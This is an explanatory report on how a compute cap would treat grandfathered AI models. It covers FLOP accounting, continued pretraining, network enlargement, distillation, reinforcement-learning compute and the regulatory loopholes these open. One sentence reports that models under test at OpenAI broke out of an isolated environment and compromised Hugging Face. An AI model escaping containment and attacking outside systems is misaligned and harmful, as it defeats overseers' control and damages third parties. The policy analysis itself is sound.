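# Continued training of grandfathered AI models under a compute cap

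## What a compute cap limits and what a grandfathered model is exempt from

A compute cap forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation from a certain date, called the cutoff. Whoever drafts the cap must decide what happens to models that companies trained before then. They can let people keep and use those models, even ones whose training went over the limit. Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering, and the models it covers are grandfathered models. Developers usually keep training a finished model and use it to make other models. How far a grandfathered model could still improve under a cap, and whether that freedom would reward companies for rushing out large models before the cutoff, depend on how training works, how regulators count computation and what the exemption covers.

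### Training compute

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Training adjusts the parameters, usually in two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts it to predict each next token. Post-training follows, and may use written examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The model from which any further training starts is the base model. Engineers often reserve that term for a freshly pretrained network, but a finished commercial product can also be a base model, and this is the relevant case under a cap.

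Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition. This total differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled.

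For pretraining there is a rule of thumb that gives the total in one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back through the network to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Pretraining a model with 500 billion parameters (5×10^11) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7×10^13) therefore takes 6 × 5×10^11 × 1.7×10^13, or about 5×10^25 FLOP. If a network uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in the calculation. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training, and so knows the total in advance. Reinforcement learning fits the formula less neatly because the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from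 them, and whether generating them counts as training is partly a matter of definition.

### Why a cap counts computation

Advocates of a compute cap are worried about what a model can do, and they use computation as a proxy for that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the abilities of the resulting system, but nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training, and a test can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model exists. The FLOP total is available earlier and corresponds roughly to performance.

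Outsiders can also check it, because large totals need a lot of conspicuous hardware. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars and take 730 days on 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. At the same rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a hundred million dollars and take two centuries on those 16 chips, so only the operator of a big data centre could complete it in a useful time.

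The FLOP total is an imperfect measure of a model's ability, including for grandfathered models, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation required falls about threefold a year, and suspects that the recent pace is much faster. At threefold a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP would, after two years, produce the ability that once took 9×10^26. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore assumes that a limit on training compute would not pause AI development, even if governments set it below the amounts in common use. Scher and colleagues reach a similar view and would also restrict research on algorithms.

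The other weakness is that the effect of computation on ability may depend on the stage of training. Researchers have studied this link fairly well for pretraining, but MIRI concedes that it is much less certain for computation spent on post-training or on running the model. Post-training is a large part of what a developer would do to an existing model, and a given number of FLOP might add far more or far less ability there than in pretraining. A cap that treats all FLOP alike would then be too loose or too strict.

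A cap also differs from the compute thresholds that governments have written so far. A cap makes training above it unlawful, while a developer who crosses a threshold may go on training but takes on duties such as reporting or testing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also has a compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum cost of $100 million. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute this way, to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

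### Where proposals stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026 no country appears to have a compute cap in force, and the closest American proposals set their limits in other ways. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new agency has written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the ban in terms of capabilities, and press accounts mention no FLOP limit for the pause. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also proposed a limit based on capability when he asked Congress on 30 November to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He still considers a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable",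 as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him. Anthropic has voluntarily put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and can end this pause when it chooses. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a dispute over a proposal in which 10^25 FLOP is the threshold where safety rules would begin to apply, rather than a maximum. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies move computing power away from capabilities research, which limits a company's activity but sets no maximum for a model. Scher and colleagues do propose a true cap, and they grant that the political will for it does not exist. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January with a mandate to act on AI, though Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech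 Policy Roundup*, call the shape of that effort "as yet unclear".

### Why proposals exempt existing models

Scher and colleagues decided against outlawing the possession and use of existing models above the cap, partly because such a ban would not work. Many developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, as files that anyone may download. Once thousands of people hold copies, no authority can collect them all. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these have open weights or soon will. Governments cannot stop people from running open-weight models, but they can stop large-scale further training of them, because it needs many chips, which inspectors can monitor.

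The other reason is that people already use these models. Scher and colleagues want to stop further advances while preserving safe uses of existing AI, and the MIRI explanation states that people may keep using models from before the agreement, including those above the cap.

These reasons do not apply equally to every model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, a government could order it to switch the model off, and the loss to users is the only reason not to. A higher cap would exempt fewer and larger models, and the argument that released weights cannot be recalled would then depend on how many of those models had open weights.

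Both reasons also depend on existing models being safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. MIRI judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in this way. In late July 2026, according to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it makes the safety of existing models harder to assume, so MIRI's judgement needs to be revisited.

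The two reasons support only keeping a model as it is. The fact that nobody can recall a file doesn't justify letting its developer improve it without limit, and users who depend on a model today lose nothing if it stays the same. Some later training is justified separately, since a developer may need to repair a security flaw or update the model's knowledge. A drafter can allow this, as the MIRI draft does, with a post-cutoff allowance, a fixed amount of computation that developers may add to a grandfathered model.

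### How the exemption can grow

A trained model is a file of numbers, and even one step of further training produces a different file. An exemption for "the model" is therefore ambiguous. It may cover only the file as it stood at the cutoff, or it may cover the product, which companies tend to update under the same name for as long as they sell it. Under the second reading, whatever the developer later makes from the original is also exempt. Drafters can write rules that take into account what a model could become. The Sanders–Casar bill, as summarized by MeriTalk, counts as superintelligence any system that "can easily be modified" to show the forbidden capabilities. A rule based on FLOP needs some equivalent provision.

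A hypothetical case makes the difference measurable. Suppose that a cap of 10^26 FLOP takes effect, and that three models exist at the cutoff.

| Model | Training compute at the cutoff | Share of the cap | Could a developer train its equal from scratch afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^24 FLOP | 1% | Yes |
| Middle | 5×10^25 FLOP | 50% | Yes |
| Large | 5×10^26 FLOP | 500% | No |

Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 4×10^24 FLOP, which is four times Small. EconoTimes associates leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, twice Large. Large is lawful only because it predates the cap. Small and Middle are under the cap and would be lawful without an exemption, so for them the question is how the rule treats computation that their developers add later.

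The simplest form of the gap is uncounted computation. If the exemption covers Large as a product, its developer can use another 5×10^26 FLOP to train it further and bring the total to 10^27, ten times what a newcomer may use on a new model. Past computation can also go uncounted without an exemption. Suppose that regulators start every model's count at zero on the day of the cutoff. The developer of Middle may then add a full 10^26 FLOP and end with 1.5×10^26, which is 1.5 times the cap. If the cap applied to cumulative compute, meaning the sum over every stage of a model's training, Middle would have only 5×10^25 FLOP left to use.

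A limit that applies to each training run separately does not cap a model's total training compute, even if every operation is counted. A developer could take Small, train it with 9×10^25 FLOP, save the result and begin a new run from there. Ten such runs add 9×10^26 FLOP, which leaves the descendant of Small with almost twice the training compute of Large. Each run would be lawful, and an inspector could record each one correctly without anyone adding them up. Scher and colleagues word the limits in their draft as limits on a run, so the effect of those limits depends heavily on where one run ends and the next begins.

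A developer can also transfer ability from one model to another without training the first any further. Suppose a developer trains a new network from scratch, using 5×10^25 FLOP, on answers that Large has written. This is distillation, with Large as the teacher and the new network as the student. A regulator who adds up every run in the student's history gets 5×10^25 FLOP, half the cap. That total leaves out the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Large, although the student owes part of its ability to that training. Freezing Large on the day of the cutoff would not help, since the developer never alters it. To catch this, a regulator would have to trace the student's lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model was trained, copied, merged or distilled. A developer could also combine the routes by training Large further outside any count and then distilling the improved version into a student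 that stays under the cap.

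## Continued pretraining and enlargement of an existing model

The most direct way to improve a grandfathered model is to continue pretraining it. The developer loads the saved parameters and trains the network on more text, as in the original run. Many groups already do this with other people's models, because the original training costs too much to repeat. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a report on Hebrew language models, gives that reason for starting from three finished models, the largest with 24 billion parameters. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the same approach for Southeast Asian languages, using two Nvidia models with 30 and 120 billion parameters. The software company Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, on a large body of code. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's prediction errors on Cursor's own code fell steadily during this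 training.

These projects all specialised a general model. A company under a cap might instead want to improve a leading model in all areas, and most of the evidence on that comes from much smaller experiments.

### Restarting the training

A developer starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters saved during training. The final checkpoint is the obvious choice, but the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters, is usually low by then. Developers usually raise the rate quickly at the start of pretraining, hold it high for most of the run and lower it near the end so that the parameters settle. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, lowered it to a tenth of its peak over roughly the last tenth of the steps. New data changes the model slowly at such a low rate, so a developer who resumes training raises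 the rate again and lowers it once more at the end.

The model's predictions get worse for a while after the learning rate goes up, and then improve. Liew and Kato kept the rate low throughout with a small model and got a worse result than when they raised it. A developer who saved a checkpoint from before the rate came down can start there and avoid the disruption. Drafters would have to decide whether an exemption for a finished model also covers its earlier checkpoints.

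The best learning rate also depends on how much the model has already learned about the new data. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) estimates this by converting the earlier training into an equivalent amount of compute for the new data. One of its test models had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens, which took about 2.9×10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb. Based on how well the model predicted the new text, that training was equivalent to only about 7×10^20 FLOP on the new data. A model's FLOP total can therefore greatly overstate how much it has already learned about unfamiliar material.

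Training on new data can also weaken a model's old abilities, because adjustments that improve one kind of prediction may worsen another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the original data into the new. In one set of Liew and Kato's runs, a quarter of the data came from the original pretraining.

### Enlarging the network

Continued pretraining doesn't change the size of the network, which limits how well it can predict. A developer can raise that limit by building a larger network and filling it with copies of the trained parameters. To widen the network, the developer duplicates units within each layer and scales down their outputs, so that the larger network at first gives the same answers as the old one. To deepen it, the developer copies whole layers. Stacking puts a copy of the full sequence of layers on top of the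 original, while interposition puts a copy of each layer directly after that layer.

In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that interposition works better than stacking for well-trained models. In a trained network, the average size of the parameters rises gradually through most of the layers. Stacking breaks this pattern by putting a copy of the first layer directly after the last, so part of the further training goes into restoring it.

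Another method turns the model into a mixture-of-experts network by copying parts of it. In such a network, a layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. This allows many more parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains how to convert an ordinary, or dense, network. The developer splits a block into two halves, duplicates each half and sets up the router so that it always picks one copy of each. The output is initially unchanged, and the copies specialise as training continues. When Wang and colleagues added experts to a model that already had some, they put a little random noise into the copies to help them diverge, which raised accuracy by about 1%.

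Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that enlarging an existing model saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. At face value, 10^26 FLOP spent on an enlarged model would be equivalent to 1.25×10^26 to 4.2×10^26 FLOP in a fresh run. That range comes from a handful of experiments, mostly on early language models with at most a few hundred million parameters. One method saved 44.7% on BERT-Base and 22.5% on GPT2-Medium. Another saved 76% on DeiT-B, an image classifier, and 39.2% on BERT-Base. Pistillo and Villalobos note that researchers did not design these experiments to measure such savings, and the range is weak evidence for a model a thousand times larger.

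In a better test, Wang and colleagues enlarged a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters using a trillion tokens. Its average accuracy was 10.6% higher than that of a model trained from scratch with as much compute as the enlargement used. This comparison does not count the compute used to train the original model. In a separate comparison that did, enlargement was about as good as training from scratch or slightly better. So the gain came largely from compute already used, and a rule that does not count this compute would let the developer benefit from it without using any of its allowance under the cap.

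*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The developers chose not to convert a dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, since training the dense model first would have used tokens that could have trained the final network directly. They consider conversion attractive when a suitable model already exists and the further training is short. Both conditions would hold for the owner of a grandfathered model with a small post-cutoff compute allowance.

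### Diminishing returns

Liew and Kato measured how the value of further pretraining depends on the pretraining a model has already had. They pretrained networks of six sizes, from 15 million to about 1 billion parameters, on web text. They saved checkpoints along the way and continued training from each for different lengths of time. In some runs they kept the model the same size and trained it on code or mathematics, and in others they enlarged it and trained it on web text again. The study took more than 450 runs.

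Their measure was the loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. The results fit this formula:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N^(−β) + E

L is the final loss. D₁ is the number of tokens in the original pretraining, D₂ the number in the further training, and N the number of parameters. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A and B scale the two terms they appear in, and α₁, α₂, α₃ and β set how quickly those terms shrink. The B term depends only on N, so further training at the same model size cannot reduce it.

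The saturation comes from α₃. As the original pretraining gets longer, ln D₁ grows and weakens the exponent on D₂, so each further token removes a smaller share of the loss. Liew and Kato's constants for stacking are α₂ = 0.119 and α₃ = 0.003. For a base model pretrained on a trillion tokens, ln D₁ is 27.6 and the strength of the exponent is 0.119 − 0.003 × 27.6, or 0.036. Using ten times as many further tokens then multiplies the first term in the formula by 10^(−0.036), which reduces it by 8%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with α₂ = 0.126 and α₃ = 0.001 for continued pretraining on code.

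| Tokens in the original pretraining | Fall in the first term from tenfold further training: code, same size | Fall in the first term from tenfold further training: web text, after stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21% | 11% |
| 1 trillion | 20% | 8% |
| 10 trillion | 20% | 7% |

Saturation is pronounced for stacking and slight for code. The published constants are rounded, though, so α₃ could be anywhere between 0.0025 and 0.0035, and the fall in the bottom right cell could be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Scale is also a problem, because the largest base model in the experiments had a billion parameters and the table's longest pretraining is far longer than any Liew and Kato ran.

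Despite saturation, a well-trained base can still be the better starting point. Liew and Kato doubled the size of a half-billion-parameter model by stacking. After 148 billion further tokens, the loss was 2.200 if the base had seen 9 billion tokens and 2.191 if it had seen 74 billion. After 258 billion further tokens, the losses were 2.166 and 2.162, so the longer-trained base was still ahead, but by about half as much. The formula implies that the order should eventually reverse, but Liew and Kato found no clear sign of this. Wang and colleagues also found that more compute in the base gave a better enlarged model.

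The effect has no settled explanation. In Liew and Kato's runs, the adjustments computed during training were larger for models with long pretraining. They take this as a sign that small changes to such a model's parameters have large effects, which makes further training harder. Stacking itself may also cause some of the saturation that follows it, given Wang and colleagues' findings on broken layer patterns, but it can't cause all of it, because widened networks saturated too.

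A related worry is that too much pretraining makes a model harder to post-train. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) named this "catastrophic overtraining" in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They found that a model with more pretraining sometimes ends up worse after post-training than one with less, especially if the tasks in the two stages differ. They left open which pretraining settings make the problem severe, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines one candidate, the learning rate. Cursor's engineers, by contrast, tried three amounts of continued pretraining on code with a smaller model and found that the benefits carried over to later reinforcement learning. Their case was favourable because the continued pretraining prepared the model for the tasks that followed. A developer of a grandfathered model would have to test for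 the problem, and a failed attempt could use up much of a limited compute allowance.

### Recycling under a cap

*The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argued that developers would gain little from building new models on old ones because training compute was growing so fast. If each year's largest run uses r times the compute of the last, the newest run eventually accounts for (r − 1)/r of all the compute spent so far. At the growth rate of the time, 4.2-fold a year, that share is 76%. Even a developer who carried over all earlier compute without loss would therefore have only 1.3 times the compute of a fresh run.

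The advantage is much larger when compute grows slowly. Epoch AI estimated it at 4.1 times when compute grows 1.3-fold a year, the rate that better hardware alone would give. Under a cap the largest lawful fresh run stops growing, so the growth factor r is 1. A developer could then make five full-size runs, each building on the last, and accumulate five times the compute of a newcomer. In practice some of the value is lost each time. For new models that learn from an old one's outputs, Epoch AI assumed that a fraction α of the earlier compute carries over. With r at 1 the advantage levels off at 1/(1 − α), which is twofold if half carries over and tenfold if nine tenths does. The argument was sound while training runs were growing fast, but its main premise fails under a cap.

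Epoch AI also objected that a developer who reuses old parameters is partly stuck with the old design as algorithms improve. This objection still applies. Epoch AI represented it with a fraction β, the share of new algorithmic progress that an old model can use. Its equation gives a rough forecast for Large, the hypothetical model trained with five times the cap of 10^26 FLOP. The forecast here assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, the estimate MIRI cites, and that the developer may add 10^26 FLOP to Large every year. In the table, 1 is what a full run at the cap achieves with the algorithms of the cutoff date.

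| Years after the cutoff | Fresh run at the cap | Large, left alone | Large, trained further (β = 1) | Large, trained further (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 17 | 11 |
| 3 | 27 | 5 | 44 | 24.5 |

Without further training, Large loses its lead after about a year and a half. If training continues, it stays ahead as long as it can use every new algorithm, but falls behind in the third year if it can use only half of the algorithmic progress. Saturation would lower the figures in the last two columns. If governments also restrict research on algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, fresh runs would take longer to catch up with Large.

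Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a rough research note, models a more extreme case in which AI systems have taken over algorithms research. A model trained with 10^29 FLOP over 100 days keeps training on half of the same hardware. After 60 days its total effective compute is only 1.6×10^29 FLOP, because the original run was so large. By day 200 it is 1.3×10^30, because better algorithms make each new operation far more effective. An allowance fixed in FLOP would likewise become more valuable as algorithms improved.

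### Running out of data

At a fixed network size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so doubling a model's training compute takes as many additional tokens as the original run used. *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute has been growing fourfold a year. A cap on new training runs would slow the growth in demand for text, but the developer of a very large exempted model would still need a great deal of it.

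Reusing text helps up to a point. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes through the same data work almost as well as new data. Further passes brought worthwhile gains until roughly the 16th, and gains ended at 40. Their formula implied that repetition beyond that has no effect, but later experiments show that it does harm. When Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, too many passes raised the loss. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same for general and specialised text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the damage grows faster than the number of repetitions and is worse for larger models and smaller datasets. The four-pass rule may therefore be too generous for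 the largest exempted models.

Developers can get more out of the same text by other means. Kim and colleagues penalized large parameters up to 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, this is worth about five times as much data, but they tested it on at most 1.6 billion tokens, some ten thousand times less than a large commercial model uses. Averaging also requires several new models, each of which could stay under the cap, so a newcomer could use it as well as the owner of an exempted model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simpler technique, randomly hiding parts of the training text, is worth about 1.3 times as much unique data.

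### How far each model could go

Assigning sizes to the three hypothetical models makes these limits concrete. Small has 70 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2.4 trillion tokens, Middle has 500 billion parameters and was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens, and Large has 2 trillion parameters and was pretrained on 42 trillion tokens.

Small has the most room under the cap. Its developer may add 9.9×10^25 FLOP even if the model's earlier compute counts. Using all of that at 70 billion parameters would take 236 trillion tokens, or about 14 passes through a dataset as big as Middle's, and would waste much of the compute. Enlarging the model would use the compute better. But anyone may still train a model like Small and enlarge it, so Small's developer gains almost nothing from having trained it before the cutoff.

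Middle can add 5×10^25 FLOP of training if the cap is cumulative, or 10^26 if the count restarts at the cutoff. With a restart, it would train on another 33 trillion tokens, for a total of 50 trillion. Three passes through its original data, including the first, would supply that total, so a shortage of text need not prevent the training. Liew and Kato expect further training on the same kind of data to work like one longer run, in which the part of the loss that depends on data falls by about 6% for each doubling of tokens. On that estimate, this part of Middle's loss would fall by 6% under a cumulative cap and 10% if the count restarts.

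Stacking looks unpromising for Middle. Liew and Kato calculate the point at which the original pretraining stops helping, because a new model of the larger size would do just as well with only the further training. For a base model of 100 billion parameters, that point is 13 trillion tokens in each stage, and their formula gives about 4.5 trillion for a model of Middle's size. Middle was pretrained on far more than that. Its developer could train a trillion-parameter model from scratch on 17 trillion tokens for roughly 10^26 FLOP, right at the cap, and by this estimate would get a better model than by stacking Middle and training it on the same number of tokens. The estimate extrapolates by a factor of 500 from experiments on models of up to a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues succeeded with enlargement, but they trained on far fewer tokens, so their result does not contradict the estimate.

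Large's developer has no such alternative, since a fresh run of equal size would be illegal. An allowance of 10^26 FLOP would add 20% to Large's training compute and 8 trillion tokens to its data. That increase in compute is slightly above the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos expect a detectable improvement, and it would lower the data-dependent part of the loss by less than 2%. A developer free to double the compute to 10^27 FLOP could lower that part of the loss by about 6%, and could do so by training on the original text a second time. At the growth rate Epoch AI used in 2023, the compute of the industry's largest runs doubled in about six months, so this doubling would be useful but modest by past standards. Training targeted at code or another specialised subject could bring larger gains within that subject.

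If four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, Large would not run out of useful data until about 2×10^27 FLOP, twenty times the cap. Returns would shrink well before then, and the part of the loss that depends on network size would not fall unless the developer enlarged the model, which would increase the compute needed for each token. Most of Large's advantage over a newcomer would still come from the 5×10^26 FLOP used before the cutoff, so having a large model by then is worth more to a company than the right to continue pretraining.

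## Large-scale reinforcement learning on an existing model

Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids the shortage of text, because the model produces its own training material by attempting tasks. It can be applied to a finished model without changing the network's size. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) credits RL with many of the most important abilities of current models, including long reasoning before an answer and independent work on multi-step tasks.

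### One step of training

In a typical experiment by Khatri and colleagues, each step starts with 48 mathematics problems. The model attempts each problem 16 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. These 768 attempts, called rollouts, can each run to about 14,000 tokens. A program then checks the answers and scores the rollouts. For tasks with no single correct answer, another model can do the scoring.

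The training software compares each rollout's score with the average for the same problem. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct rollout is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. The next step begins with the adjusted model. If all 16 rollouts succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

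The rule of thumb for pretraining also gives the compute needed for a step, with two operations per parameter for each token generated and six for each token trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 512 problems per step, with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 8,192. If the average rollout has 8,000 tokens, about half the maximum they allowed, a step involves 65.5 million tokens.

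| Part of the step | Calculation | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | 2 × 1.4×10^10 × 6.55×10^7 | 1.8×10^18 | 25% |
| Updating the parameters | 6 × 1.4×10^10 × 6.55×10^7 | 5.5×10^18 | 75% |
| Total | | 7.3×10^18 | 100% |

Their main runs lasted 200 steps, which comes to about 1.5×10^21 FLOP on these assumptions. Pretraining a network of the same size on 10 trillion tokens would take nearly 600 times as much compute.

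The split between generation and updates depends on the method. If the software skips updates for problems whose rollouts all got the same score, generation's share of the compute rises to 40% when such problems make up half of the batch, and to 77% when they make up nine tenths. A scoring model as large as the model being trained would add another 1.8×10^18 FLOP if it read each rollout once.

Generation also takes more chip time per FLOP than updating the model does. An update can process all the tokens of a rollout together, but the model has to generate them one after another, which leaves much of each chip idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu of Epoch AI assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%. Their appendix gives an even lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. At 25% for pretraining and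 10% for RL, a FLOP of RL takes 2.5 times as many chip-hours as a FLOP of pretraining. RL therefore looks larger relative to pretraining when measured in chip-hours or money than in FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, would by default count all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. If a cap counts both the rollouts and the updates, an allowance of 10^26 FLOP would cover about 6 trillion rollout tokens on Large, the hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters. That is enough for 125 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each.

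### How much computation developers add

RL initially used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, used 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for RL, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If that percentage compares chip-hours, the share in FLOP was probably lower, around 1.5% at the chip speeds assumed above. RL compute then rose quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase between o1 and o3, and xAI for a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These comparisons don't give RL's share of total training compute or establish that o1 and o3 were trained from the same base model.

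Cursor has reported much higher shares of additional training for its coding models. Composer 2, released in March 2026, and Composer 2.5, released in May, both start from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts the share of additional training and RL at 85%.

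With the same base in both models, these shares imply that Cursor added three times the base's compute for Composer 2 and 5.7 times for Composer 2.5. The additional training nearly doubled between the two versions. Cursor's published scores rose as well:

| Test of programming ability | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% |
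| CursorBench v3.1, Cursor's own test | 52.2% | 63.2% |

A developer can thus make a clearly better model from an old base within about two months. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from RL, because Cursor's 85% figure combines RL with continued pretraining, and Cursor also changed its methods between versions. One new technique addresses the problem that a single score for a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens gives little indication of which decision was wrong. The software inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of a mistake and trains the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. It is also unclear what the 85% measures. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* calls it a share of the compute budget. If that means money or chip-hours, the share in FLOP would be smaller.

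The table below applies these precedents to the hypothetical models to show how much a cap of 10^26 FLOP could restrict. It uses each model's compute at the cutoff as the base and counts the published shares as shares of FLOP.

| Precedent | Added compute, relative to the base | Added to Middle | Added to Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL only | 0.04 times | 1.9×10^24 FLOP | 1.9×10^25 FLOP |
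| Composer 2, all additional training | 3 times | 1.5×10^26 FLOP | 1.5×10^27 FLOP |
| Composer 2.5, all additional training | 5.7 times | 2.8×10^26 FLOP | 2.8×10^27 FLOP |

Middle's developer could easily match the ratio for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but it could not lawfully match the ratio for Composer 2, even if the count restarted at the cutoff. For Large, an allowance of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth of its base compute, which is well above the DeepSeek-R1-Zero ratio and far below the Composer ratios. An exemption with no limit on later training would let Large's developer use 28 times the cap.

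It can also be hard to tell which version of a product a cap exempts. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on its users' reactions and releases improved checkpoints several times a day. It also uses earlier versions of Composer to set up the software environments in which later ones train. Erben and colleagues note that OpenAI's frequent updates similarly make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one.

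In May, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, instead of continuing to build on Kimi. That fits Epoch AI's argument that old base models lose their value while training runs grow quickly. A compute cap would end that rapid growth.

### How performance rises with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours for what they describe as the first large systematic study of RL compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each test problem. The researchers varied the training method one choice at a time, combined the best choices, and trained a model with the resulting method for 100,000 chip-hours. A curve they fitted to the first half of that run closely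 predicted the second half.

The curve is S-shaped:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, which R approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the best method in one set of comparisons. With that value, a model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

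The estimated ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.61, plus or minus 0.02. The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, as did larger batches. A regulator couldn't infer a grandfathered model's limit from where one run levelled off, because a better method might raise that limit without additional FLOP.

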